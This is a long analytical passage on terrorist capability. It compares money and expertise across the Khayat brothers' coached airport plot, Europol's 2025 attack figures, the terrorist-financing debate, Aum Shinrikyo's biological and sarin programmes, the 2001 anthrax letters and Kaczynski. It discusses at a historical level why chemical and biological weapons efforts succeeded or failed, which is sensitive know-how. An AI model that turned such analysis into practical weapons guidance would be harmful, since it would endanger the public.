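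Andrew Zammit's *Operation Silves* (2020) describes the most ambitious coached plot, which came close to succeeding. Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, two brothers in Sydney, came into contact with an operative through their brother Tarek, who had joined the Islamic State in Syria. The operative had bomb components sent to them from abroad and guided them by message as they assembled the device.

On 15 July 2017 Khaled took the bomb to Sydney airport in luggage meant for a fourth brother, Amer, who was flying to Abu Dhabi and did not know about the bomb. The luggage was too heavy at check-in, so Khaled removed the bomb and took it home, and the flight left safely. The brothers then began work on a device to release poisonous gas. They were far from finishing it when police arrested them on 29 July, after a tip from a foreign intelligence service. Courts sentenced Khaled to 40 years in prison and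 Mahmoud to 36.

The operative sent the brothers parts as well as advice. They might never have obtained the parts themselves, and having them spared the brothers the work at which the Glasgow attackers had failed. A chatbot could not have sent the parts. The brothers had to do more of the work on the gas device themselves, and they made little progress, though they had only two weeks.

The bomb may not have worked. But the plot failed because of a baggage limit, and the brothers might easily have packed less, so the failure is weak evidence that coaching cannot work. It does show a limit of remote help, since the operative was thousands of miles away and apparently did not make sure they weighed the bag. The tip came only after the attempt at the airport, so the messages had not exposed the brothers in time.

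### Attacks in 2025

Recent attacks in the European Union have mostly been simpler. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2025, based on figures from member states. Twenty-four were jihadist, the same number as in 2024. The attackers completed nine of these, killing five people and injuring 81, an average of less than one death per completed attack. The authorities foiled the other 15.

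Stabbing was the most common method across all ideologies, with 15 cases. Bombing came second with 11, but that figure includes attempts that failed or that police stopped. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks. Nine of them used blades, one a gun, one a vehicle and one an incendiary device, and none used explosives. Such weapons cost almost nothing. Oftedal notes that a woman who tried to kill a British member of parliament in 2010 had bought her knives for £2.

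Europol suggests that simple attacks may reflect a lack of experience, or of a network that could supply resources and guidance. This explanation does not separate money from competence, but one would expect people who lack both to use knives. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium who followed the Islamic State's ideology tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure. The authorities detected them because they had searched the internet to learn how. Trying to recruit a specialist might also have exposed them.

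These figures are not directly comparable with Oftedal's, because she included Britain, which has since left the EU, and counted only well-documented plots, whereas member states report whatever their own laws treat as terrorism. Europol also warns that wider access to technology, including drones and 3D-printed weapons, is making sophisticated attacks easier, even for people acting alone. But its 2025 figures do not yet show lone attackers succeeding with either.

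### Does following the money still help?

Peter Neumann, a terrorism scholar at King's College London, argued in the American magazine Foreign Affairs that watching bank transfers may be pointless when plots cost so little. *Don't Follow the Money* (Neumann, 2017) begins with President George W. Bush, who called money "the lifeblood of terrorist operations" and ordered a freeze on suspected terrorists' funds within two weeks of September 11. Five days after that order, the UN Security Council told all states to suppress terrorist financing.

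Foreign Affairs' *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism*, a reply to Neumann, quotes his claims that "the war on terrorist financing has failed" and that there is no evidence it ever thwarted a terrorist campaign. He wanted governments to shift their attention away from banks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don't Follow the Money*, from a Washington group that campaigns against regulation, adds that monitoring costs financial firms billions of dollars, which they pass on to customers and shareholders, without improving security.

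Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, who have both worked on terrorist finance at the US Treasury, disagreed. They granted that financial measures are "no panacea" but argued that governments had always meant them to be one part of a wider strategy (Levitt and Bauer 2017). In a fuller defence, *Terror Financing Typologies and the Means of Combating Them*, Bauer and Levitt (2022) point out that an organisation needs a steady income even when its attacks are cheap. By their account, al-Qaeda's annual budget fell from about $30 million before September 11 to a few million by 2004 and less than $1 million by 2010. In 2005 its deputy leader wrote to the head of its Iraqi branch to ask for money.

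Financial measures account for only part of the fall in al-Qaeda's budget. Much of the original budget had gone to the Taliban, and al-Qaeda no longer had to make those payments after the Taliban lost power in 2001. The war in Afghanistan also destroyed camps that al-Qaeda had funded with some of the rest.

Bauer and Levitt also argue that payments are a useful source of intelligence. A US Treasury programme that searches records of international transfers had produced more than 18,000 leads for European authorities by February 2016, and it helped investigators after the 2015 Paris attacks. The number of leads does not show how many plots were prevented, and help after an attack does not protect its victims, though it may lead police to accomplices.

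Their best example of prevention is the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. They write that British investigators helped stop it by tracing large transfers, disguised as earthquake relief, from an Islamic charity to the suspects. Oftedal is more cautious about the charity. An official inquiry found that the charity could not account for all its funds, but the inquiry could neither prove nor disprove that any had gone to terrorism. Tracing the payments may still have helped the police, even if nobody could show what they were for.

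Bauer and Levitt answer that even cheap attacks cost something, and that people who cannot use banks must take more risks. They cite Ismail Issa, an Islamic State operative whom police arrested on his way from Germany to Syria. The group had sent him with cash to buy supplies because its members could no longer transfer money safely. The case shows that financial controls can hamper an organisation, but it does not answer Neumann's point about self-financed cells. Issa was buying supplies for a group abroad, whereas a man who buys a knife out of his wages sends no money to anyone. Bauer and Levitt accept that attacks by individuals and small groups give investigators less time and fewer financial trails to follow.

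Oftedal thinks tighter controls after 2001 may partly explain why fewer cells received money from abroad, although her data show only that the two happened together. But she also thinks the change made the remaining cells harder to detect. Nothing in the Glasgow attackers' finances was suspicious in itself, so a bank would have had no reason to report them.

Financial controls may also have limited how competent cells became. In Oftedal's sample, outside money usually went to cells with members who had trained or fought abroad, so measures that made it harder to pay for travel or stay in touch with an organisation may have kept some cells from getting training. This is hard to test because border checks, surveillance and the loss of the Afghan camps would have had the same effect. Remote planners partly avoided this obstacle because they could advise a recruit without paying for his travel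 or sending him money.

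## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group's failures with biological and chemical weapons

Most of the European cells had little money and little skill, so it is hard to tell which shortage limited them more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test because it was rich. From 1990 it tried several times to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. In 1994 and 1995 it used sarin, a nerve agent, and killed about twenty people.

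*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of these programmes. Richard Danzig began visiting cult members in a Tokyo detention centre in 2008, and some of those he interviewed were under sentence of death. The study is weakest on biology because Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, never spoke to the researchers. They relied heavily on Tomomasa Nakagawa, the cult leader's doctor, who saw the work only occasionally. Interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison did not allow recordings, and only two of the team spoke Japanese. Police files were of limited help because detectives had focused on evidence for the sarin trials. Japan executed both Endo and Nakagawa in 2018.

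### The cult's money

Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga school. It became a religion that predicted the end of the world, and members who joined full-time gave it everything they owned. The Tokyo government at first refused to recognise Aum as a religious corporation, but gave way in August 1989 after a campaign of letters, demonstrations and threats to sue. Recognition brought tax advantages and some protection from official interference. Aum had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995.

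Japanese police thought Aum was worth about 430 million yen in 1989 and 100 billion yen in 1995, according to an article reproduced by the Cult Education Institute. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the later figure at about $1 billion and listed 16 properties in 11 prefectures, a large helicopter, boats, gold and cash. Police reportedly found 700 million yen, about $7 million, in one building.

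Much of Aum's money came from members' savings and houses. The group also sold religious training and bottles of Asahara's bath water at $20 each, and charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to his. It ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, and Japanese officials concluded that it made and sold illegal drugs. One town apparently paid it $9.2 million to leave.

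None of these figures is precise. One of the cult's leaders put its worth in March 1995 at $1.5 billion, 50% more than the official estimate. According to press reports citing the police, Aum paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, but about $300 million of that went to a Taiwanese firm for computers and parts. That $300 million was turnover in a retail business, so it is not a good measure of what the leaders could spend on weapons. The 1989 figure, worth about $3 million at the time, looks too low because the cult spent about $7 million on an election campaign within months.

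Even if the 1995 estimate was ten times too high, Aum still had $100 million, more than three times al-Qaeda's annual budget before September 11. Nobody seems to have established how much Aum spent on weapons. Bleek worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, and his review of it, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, says only that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on them.

### Believers with degrees

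Asahara lectured at universities, and many of his followers came from them. Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's science, had studied physics at Osaka University and done research at Kobe Steel. Endo had a first degree from an agricultural and veterinary university and had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto. Nakagawa had practised medicine for about a year. Masami Tsuchiya had studied chemistry to master's level at Tsukuba. Murai's "Ministry of Science and Technology", one of some two dozen departments modelled on the Japanese government, reportedly had over 300 members.

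Secret groups have trouble hiring specialists, but Aum largely avoided this by recruiting openly for a lawful religion, from which its leaders then chose a few devotees for secret work. Al-Qaeda found its fourth pilot among the men in its camps in much the same way. Aum also had little trouble with pay or loyalty, at least for a time, because these devotees had already given up their careers and property for their faith.

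It is less clear whether money attracted any of Aum's specialists. The Senate staff repeat a report that Tsuchiya, the chemist who later led the sarin work, joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's. If so, Aum's money attracted its most important specialist. Danzig and colleagues report instead that Tsuchiya had what he took to be an out-of-body experience at an Aum meditation hall in 1989 and stopped attending university the next year. In their account, his parents locked him in at home in 1991, and he escaped to the cult, where he spent a year on religious training. It seems unlikely that someone who came for the laboratories would have waited a year to use one, although the cult may have given him no choice.

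Aum did badly when it tried to buy expertise from outside. In the autumn of 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian engineers who had worked on chemical weapons. Kiyohide Hayakawa, its "construction minister", made eight trips to Russia that year, reportedly with $15 million to spend on a nuclear bomb, but did not get one. Aum had more success attracting members from Japan's military. Former members told the Senate staff that about 100 serving and former members of the Self-Defence Forces had joined, though the forces admitted to only 20.

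### Biological attempts that harmed nobody

Aum's interest in biological weapons began in 1989, when Asahara decided to have Tsutsumi Sakamoto killed. Sakamoto was a lawyer representing families who wanted their relatives back from the cult. Asahara asked his lieutenants what the strongest poison was, and Murai suggested botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria produce. The cult had none, and in November six members broke into Sakamoto's home and killed him, his wife and their one-year-old son without the toxin.

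Asahara still hoped to take power by election. He and 24 followers stood for parliament in February 1990. They had decided that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. Asahara won 1,783 votes, and none of the 25 won a seat. Soon afterwards he ordered Endo, Murai and two others to obtain botulinum toxin.

That spring, members drove three trucks around the Tokyo area and released what they had made near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The leaders already had reason to doubt the product. One member had fallen into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa's tests on mice had also found no clear effect.

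Asahara had told his followers that a disaster was coming and that they could escape it at a three-day seminar on the island of Ishigaki. About 1,000 came, and many of them joined full-time, which meant giving up their property. The attack failed, but the seminar was one of the cult's best recruiting events and probably brought in a good deal of money. Its success would not have made the leaders more eager to find out why the attack had failed.

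In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in the purchase of land, not knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. Aum's leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities.

They began again in 1992 with the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1993 members released their product from the roof of a cult building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, and some birds and pets apparently died, though nobody knows whether the release killed them. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the 1995 subway attack. Aum next released a version of the same product from a truck, with no known victims. It also returned to botulinum toxin and used it against individuals and a subway station, again without result.

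Asahara concluded from these failures that the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that American officials planned such a deception, but agrees that biological terrorism is harder than people often suppose.

Someone may have fallen ill and doctors may have put it down to another cause. But the members who made and released these products were exposed to them most, and they reported no illness.

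### Sarin at Matsumoto and Tokyo

The cult also began work on chemical weapons in 1990, stopped after the arrests, and got further once Tsuchiya was available. By 1994 it had sarin, and the subway attack of March 1995 was its third release of the agent in a year, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The first release, in March 1994, was an attempt to kill the leader of Soka Gakkai, a rival religious movement. It failed and exposed the attackers to the sarin.

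On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, in central Japan, near the lodgings of three judges hearing a land dispute against the cult. The wind changed and the judges survived, but seven people in the neighbourhood died. The police did not trace the attack to Aum and at first suspected a local man, Yoshiyuki Kono, whose wife was among the worst injured.

In March 1995 the police were preparing to raid the cult. Documents reviewed by Senate staff indicate that Aum members in the Self-Defence Forces warned the cult about the raid, and that the warning led it to attack first. On 20 March, during the morning rush hour, members released sarin on five subway trains heading for Tokyo's government district. Two days later the police raided Aum's buildings and made hundreds of arrests, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.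 They found Asahara in May.

Sources give different death tolls mainly because some victims died later. In October 1995 the Senate staff counted 12 dead in Tokyo. Zanders writes that 13 "eventually died", and most later accounts use that number. Another woman, whom the attack had left severely disabled, died in 2020. The usual figure for Matsumoto is seven, but Fox News gives eight in its report on the Danzig study. The eighth was Kono's wife, Sumiko, who never recovered and died in 2008. Global Security Newswire's total of 20 adds 13 and seven, and including the 2008 and 2020 deaths brings it to 22. Figures for the injured in Tokyo range from about 3,800 to more than 6,000, presumably depending on whether they include everyone who went to hospital.

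### Why the biology failed

Danzig and colleagues suggest several technical reasons for the biological failures but cannot say for certain which mattered. The underlying causes are clearer, and several involve how the cult ran its programme.

Endo had trained in virology, but the cult asked him to work with bacteria, and Bleek writes that he lacked the tacit knowledge that work demands. A man working under him on the toxin was a physicist. Asahara and Murai were unlikely to notice the mistake, because Endo was qualified on paper and people outside biology may not see much difference between one biologist and another.

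Secrecy made the mistake hard to correct. About a dozen leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves and even drove the trucks. Danzig and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a small circle protects the secret but cuts the programme off from other people's skills. The cult also preferred to do things itself, even when outsiders could have done them better. Danzig and colleagues suggest that Asahara wanted secrecy and also believed this way was quicker and cheaper. A cult with thousands of educated members may well have included someone who could have told Endo what he was doing wrong, but he could not ask around, as a scientist in an ordinary laboratory would, without revealing the purpose.

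Deference to Asahara distorted what the leaders knew about their own programme. The cult regarded him as its only fully enlightened member, and he ranked everyone else by their zeal in religious exercises. That ranking decided who controlled money and people, so it put men in charge of weapons they could not judge. Global Security Newswire reported that leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. Dissent was dangerous. In early 1989, on Asahara's orders, five senior members strangled Shuji Taguchi, a member who wanted to leave. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with videos of sermons playing day and night. After such punishments, few members would have told Asahara that his weapon was harmless.

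In RAND's terms, Aum was good at acquiring knowledge and bad at interpreting it. The cult's rank system did have one advantage, which was that Asahara could start a weapons programme with a single order and nobody argued about the cost.

The police disrupted the programmes without understanding them. They had been slow to act on the Sakamoto murders, although someone had left an Aum badge in the flat. The Los Angeles Times (2001) describes years of complaints from neighbours, parents and former members that led to no prosecution. Yet Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional or imagined investigations set the cult back. Aum shelved its programmes several times, and Danzig said at the study's launch that "paranoia is an important disruptive factor". In 1990 an inquiry into a land deal led the leaders to destroy everything they had built.

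A group that expects a raid could also endanger the public by rushing to attack. The warning of a raid in March 1995 pushed Aum into attacking when it did. The warning probably left less time to prepare, and a group with months to plan might have killed more people. It is unclear whether Aum would otherwise have attacked later, on a larger scale, or not at all.

### Recipes and hands-on feel

Danzig explains the different results of the biological and chemical programmes partly by arguing that biology depends on hands-on feel, while chemistry relies more on recipes. Baking is a rough analogy. Someone who can cook can usually make a custard from a good cookbook, but a sourdough starter is alive and changes with the flour, the weather and how the baker treats it, so bakers learn what a healthy one looks and smells like by keeping one for months. Endo lacked the hands-on knowledge that the biological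 work required.

Chemistry also needs tacit knowledge, which Tsuchiya had gained over years in university laboratories. His work may look like recipe-following only because he already had that knowledge. Aum's case gives no evidence about what a person with no training in chemistry could do.

The factory that Aum built to mass-produce sarin is further evidence that recipes were not enough. In their first edition, in 2011, Danzig and colleagues thought that the factory had produced a little sarin. After more interviews, they concluded that Aum had made a considerable amount in the laboratory but that the factory had never reached production. The cult had the money, the building and a chemist who could make sarin on a small scale, but no engineers with experience of such a plant, which is presumably why it looked for them in Russia.

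Aum's biological and chemical programmes offer unusually good evidence about which kind of weapon is harder to make, because they shared a leader, a treasury and the same secrecy, and faced the same police, yet only the chemical programme worked. The weakness of the comparison is that the programmes had different scientists, and Tsuchiya was working in his own field while Endo was not. If Aum had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and put a physicist in charge of chemistry, the results might have been reversed. Danzig and colleagues call the reasons for the difference complex and say that many factors suggest chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists.

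Fox News quotes a rule of thumb from the study that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum was much slower. Tsuchiya finished his year of religious training in the autumn of 1992, and the cult's first known use of sarin in Zanders's account came about 18 months later. Its biologists had no success in five years of interrupted work. The order may be right, but the times seem to assume people who already have the practical skill. Trials have since put novices in laboratories to test how much of that skill a beginner can pick up.

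### What the money did achieve

Aum's money paid for laboratories, land to hide them on, and food and housing for followers, who could then work full-time. Above all, it allowed the cult to fail repeatedly. Most European cells had one chance before they attacked or the police came. Aum lost about $7 million on the election, and one of the Sakamoto murderers ran off with another $1.5 million. These losses threatened its finances for a while, but it could still abandon its facilities in 1990, start building again two years later, and fail with anthrax and again with botulinum toxin while paying for chemical weapons work.

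Aum's chemists could buy the materials they needed in Japan at the time without serious difficulty. Some American companies became suspicious of the cult's orders and refused to fill them, while others asked few questions.

How Aum spent its growing wealth suggests that it had more money than it could turn into weapons. Besides the chemical and biological programmes, it bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and set more than 100 members to making rifles. It bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. It sent members to Serbia to search the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that would cause earthquakes. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems within the group. This is speculation, but plenty of money may have made these problems worse, since Aum did not have to drop one scheme to pay for another, as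 a group with a modest budget would have.

Aum's first biological attempts came just after the election, when it was shortest of cash. Its later attempts, made when it was far richer, also failed. But after Tsuchiya joined, Aum made a working weapon. By the tests that Rodrik and his colleagues devised for economies, competence was the binding constraint, and more money would have added little.

Aum's sarin still depended on money, because Tsuchiya worked in laboratories the cult had paid for, and nobody can say what he would have managed in a rented room. Even with sarin, Aum was not especially deadly for its size. The four men who attacked London in 2005 spent less than £8,000 and killed 52 people, more than twice as many as Aum killed with sarin. Aum's total wealth is not what its attacks cost, so a ratio of dollars to deaths would mean little, but the attacks seem to have killed few people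 for such a rich group.

### Skill, organisation or luck?

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, blames much of the failure on the organisation. He thinks a paranoid and sometimes violent group, prone to fantasy, cannot easily produce sound scientific judgement, and that cults may be the groups least suited to such work. Bleek similarly blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

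Bad organisation alone does not explain the biological programme's failure, because the chemical programme did not fail, though Asahara was just as powerful there and the secrecy was as strict. Bad organisation may do more harm in some fields than in others. Tsuchiya was a good enough chemist that he could probably tell for himself whether he had succeeded. Endo needed colleagues who would question his results, and the cult had made that nearly impossible. On this view, the biological programme lacked both skill and good organisation, and more of either might have made up for some lack of the other.

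Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined because the cult faced several obstacles, any one of which would probably have stopped it. Bad luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. A member assigned to a botulinum attack on the subway in March 1995 apparently lost his nerve and omitted the toxin, but given the cult's record, it would probably have harmed nobody anyway.

Luck played a larger part in the chemical attacks. A change of wind probably saved the judges in Matsumoto, and it may have killed some of their neighbours. Aum was luckiest in how the police handled the Sakamoto case in 1989. If they had pursued it harder, most of the men who ran the weapons programmes would have been in prison before the programmes began.

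### Reassurance or warning?

After the Tokyo attack, most American officials read the case as a warning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described a fanatical group with "relatively unlimited funds" that no American agency had considered dangerous, and worried about how easily it had gained access to world markets for weapons technology. In that account, wealth and determination were nearly enough. The Senate staff wrote within months of the attack, when little was known about the biological failures. The interviews later showed how much of its money the group had wasted.

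Danzig and his colleagues warn that failure should not reassure anyone, because Aum's successes came after many failures. They were impressed by the cult's persistence through accidents, bizarre ideas and bad management. Nakagawa told them that Aum would have mass-produced sarin with a few more years, but he was a doctor, not an engineer, and was guessing. The think tank CNAS (2011) announced the first edition with a comparison to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty and some are loaded. Bleek concludes that the police should respond firmly to early, smaller crimes, because failed attacks may come before successful ones.

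The roulette comparison works if each attempt is a fresh chance. Suppose that each has a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten will work is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Money matters a lot in this case because it pays for more attempts. But the same scientist ran all of Aum's biological attempts under the same leader, whom nobody dared contradict, so the error that spoiled the first may have spoiled them all. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the group's approach can work at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Ten attempts then have about a 33 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and no number of attempts can raise this above 50 per cent. After ten failures, the chance that the approach is sound has fallen from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeated failure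 is somewhat reassuring while a group keeps doing the same thing, and much less so once it brings in new people or moves to another field.

Aum both changed course and persisted with a failed approach. It put Tsuchiya on sarin and had a weapon within a couple of years. But there is little evidence that it learned from its failures in biology, since in 1993 it went back to the toxin that had failed in 1990 and failed again. Aum's case therefore seems a stronger warning about groups that can recognise failure and change course than about groups that merely persist. Danzig also argued that smaller equipment and advances in biology have since made such work easier for small groups, which would make Aum's failures in the 1990s less reassuring.

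In a master's thesis, *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, Lucey (2021) compares Aum with the Islamic State, which made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. He concludes that a chemical weapons programme is more likely when a group has a safe place to work and can change its technical approach. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but Aum's legal status and the caution of the police did give it something close to a haven for years, in a rich democracy.

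This limits what we can learn from the case about other small actors. Aum had perhaps a hundred times as many members as a large terrorist cell, and few groups will ever have its time or money. A poorer group could not pay for so many failures. But a more sensible one might fail less often, because its members could admit mistakes and bring in the right expert. Nobody can tell from one case which difference matters more.

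Aum has had great influence despite its failures. Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, notes that even after September 11 it remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services. This is partly because there are so few other cases. Bleek knows of only one other attempt by a non-state actor to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air, the anthrax letters of 2001.

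## The 2001 anthrax letters: expertise without a large budget

Aum Shinrikyo had money, land and laboratories, but it harmed nobody with biological weapons. Six years after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. If the official account is right, the sender was a single scientist who spent almost none of his own money. However, his job gave him access to a laboratory that a private budget could not easily have bought, so the case does not show that skill is all that matters.

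### The letters and the investigation

Two letters postmarked 18 September 2001 went to the newsreader Tom Brokaw at NBC and to the New York Post. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one other envelope probably reached a media company in Florida, though nobody found it. The notes carried the date of the September 11 attacks and imitated jihadist slogans.

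Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died: a photo editor at the Florida company, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Except perhaps for the photo editor, none worked for anyone known to have been sent a letter. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated sorting centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years. Cleaning the Capitol Hill buildings alone cost $27 million.

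The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case and looked at more than 1,000 people. Their interest in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, became public in 2002, but they later concluded from genetic tests that he was innocent. In 2007 the tests pointed to a flask that the vaccine researcher Bruce Ivins had created and looked after at the same institute.

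The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Ivins. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give investigators a good reason. The anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for more than 20 years was failing, and the attacks revived it. The letters came from a postbox in Princeton, about three hours' drive from his home, outside an office of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college.

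Ivins denied any involvement. He died on 29 July 2008 after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and said he had "acted alone".

### What remains disputed

At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee examined the laboratory evidence. The committee concluded in its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) that the science alone cannot settle where the anthrax came from, and that the link to Ivins's flask is weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and investigators had not thoroughly explored that possibility.

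The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the press release for its review, states that the committee took no view on anyone's guilt and saw no classified material. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that their conclusion had never rested on science alone, and that the committee had not reviewed the interviews, searches and emails. That is a fair reply, but it places more weight on circumstantial evidence that no defence lawyer has been able to challenge in court.

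Some of the evidence against Ivins has gaps. Investigators found no spores when they searched his home and car in 2007. Frontline's *New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case* adds that the FBI, after a $100 million investigation, never proved that he posted the letters. In July 2011, government lawyers defending a lawsuit by the first victim's family filed a statement that seemed to undermine the FBI's case. The lawyers said the statement contained ten errors, and a judge let them withdraw it, according to PBS's *Judge Allows Feds to Revise Filing in Anthrax Case*.

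Paul Keim and Claire Fraser-Liggett, two geneticists who worked on the investigation, later voiced doubts in Brookings' *Anthrax Redux*. Keim said, "I don't know if Ivins sent the letters." The reporters who most strongly criticized the weaknesses in the case against Ivins did not claim to clear him. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* accepts that much of the case is unchallenged, including the location of the postbox.

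A federal judge authorised a panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which read Ivins's medical records and found the FBI's case persuasive. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggests that the panel's review may be the closest substitute for a trial. It is still not a very close one, because the Justice Department had asked for the panel and the panel's chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation.

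The official account is probably the best available, but it is not proven. How much that matters here depends on who else might have sent the letters. The committee agreed with the FBI about the strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world held. The Justice Department writes that no natural outbreak of that strain has occurred since scientists first isolated it in 1981, so the sender almost certainly got it from a laboratory, directly or through someone else. If the sender was instead one of Ivins's colleagues or a scientist at another institute, the case would still be one of an expert using an employer's resources.

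The lesson would be very different if a terrorist group had made the anthrax abroad. Late in its work, the committee learned that investigators had sampled an overseas site where such a group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The tests gave inconsistent evidence of the strain used in the letters, and the committee asked for a fuller review. Little else on the public record supports this possibility.

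How much skill the letters required is disputed. The Justice Department counts Ivins among the very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have done the work. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time involved, because nobody knows exactly how the sender did it. The case is therefore good evidence that a sender did not need much money of his own, but weaker evidence about how rare the necessary skill was. Aum's failures are better evidence on that question, and they suggest the skill was not common.

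### What the employer supplied

On the official account, Ivins can hardly have spent more than a few hundred dollars of his own money. He would have needed envelopes, photocopies and petrol for two trips to Princeton. Most European jihadist cells spent more than that, and Aum spent millions.

But the Army had employed him to work with anthrax since 1980 and had provided the building, the equipment, the protective measures and the flask. An outsider would have had to pay for much of this and could not have bought some of it. As with September 11, the plot cost leaves out what an organisation had already spent, although the Army was paying to develop vaccines, while al-Qaeda ran its camps to produce attackers.

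Ivins's job may also have helped by letting him build his skill in the open. Unlike Aum's biologists, a researcher in a lawful laboratory can get corrections from colleagues, publish his results in journals, and run experiments to see whether he has succeeded. He has to hide only the last step. Secrecy would have hindered Ivins very little, because he acquired his competence before he had anything to hide. He also needed no accomplice who might have informed on him.

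Hatfill had worked at the same institute until 1999 and had almost unrestricted access to the strain, but the FBI ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms that held the particular flask. The FBI says it also eliminated everyone else who could have reached the flask, partly because they lacked the ability or the opportunity. On the official account, access without skill was therefore not enough.

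The FBI eliminated as many as 419 people as suspects, including some at other laboratories with which Ivins had shared material. Those eliminations depended on accurate records of who had access, and a few mistakes among so many people would be enough to miss the sender. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes two security reviews of Ivins's institute from 2002, one by a team from Sandia National Laboratories and one by Army auditors. The Sandia team found that the personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. The institute also let new staff handle dangerous germs before their background checks were finished.

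The Sandia team also cited an earlier study that found 11 cases of terrorists or other private actors obtaining biological agents from legitimate collections. Yet Bleek counts only two attempts at an airborne weapon, Aum's and these letters. Some of the people in those 11 cases may never have wanted such a weapon, but the gap suggests that most of the work comes after obtaining an agent.

If an attacker needs access rather than money, monitoring bank transfers will not help, and employers have to monitor their own staff. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, but he named a psychiatrist who had seen a dangerous side of him about a year before the Army hired him. Background investigators never interviewed her. CBS News' *Panel* reports that experts concluded his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if anyone had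 followed it up.

The institute began keeping closer track of its stocks in 2003, and it now requires regular medical and psychological screening for staff who work with the most dangerous germs. This screening would probably have caught someone with Ivins's record. It is less likely to catch a dangerous person with no history of illness, and few people with a troubled history are dangerous.

### Kaczynski: skill, patience and scrap

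Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who had taught at Berkeley and whom the press called the Unabomber, had neither a large budget nor special access. Working from a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water, he mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, mostly aimed at people connected with universities, airlines and industry. He killed three people and injured 23, or 24 according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008).

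Investigators traced nearly $17,000 in cheques that Ted Kaczynski's family sent him from 1985 to 1995, about $1,700 a year. He had no regular job, and investigators believed this money paid for the bombings. The Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber Case Files Trace Trail That Led to Kaczynski* describes how they matched the cheques to the attacks. A cheque for $600 arrived six days before a bomb killed a man in Sacramento in December 1985. Kaczynski received $1,000 the month before a second killing, in December 1994, and $2,000 two months before a third.

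By Rodrik's windfall test, this pattern suggests that Kaczynski was short of money. Few other cases in this history suggest this so directly. But the investigators were trying to link him to the bombings, so they had reason to emphasise the cheques that fitted. He had also carried out several attacks before 1985, and six days is not long to turn a cheque into a bomb. The money may have paid for postage, bus fares and food, and so affected when he attacked more than how many people he could hurt.

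His materials were mostly scrap available almost anywhere, so he needed no licence, supplier or employer. He built his skill through practice. The FBI describes his bombs as increasingly sophisticated, and agents found his notes on bomb-making experiments among 40,000 handwritten pages in the cabin. His bombs killed no one in the first seven years. A small cell that the police are watching rarely has that long to learn, but he worked alone, took care to leave no forensic evidence, and told no one what he was doing.

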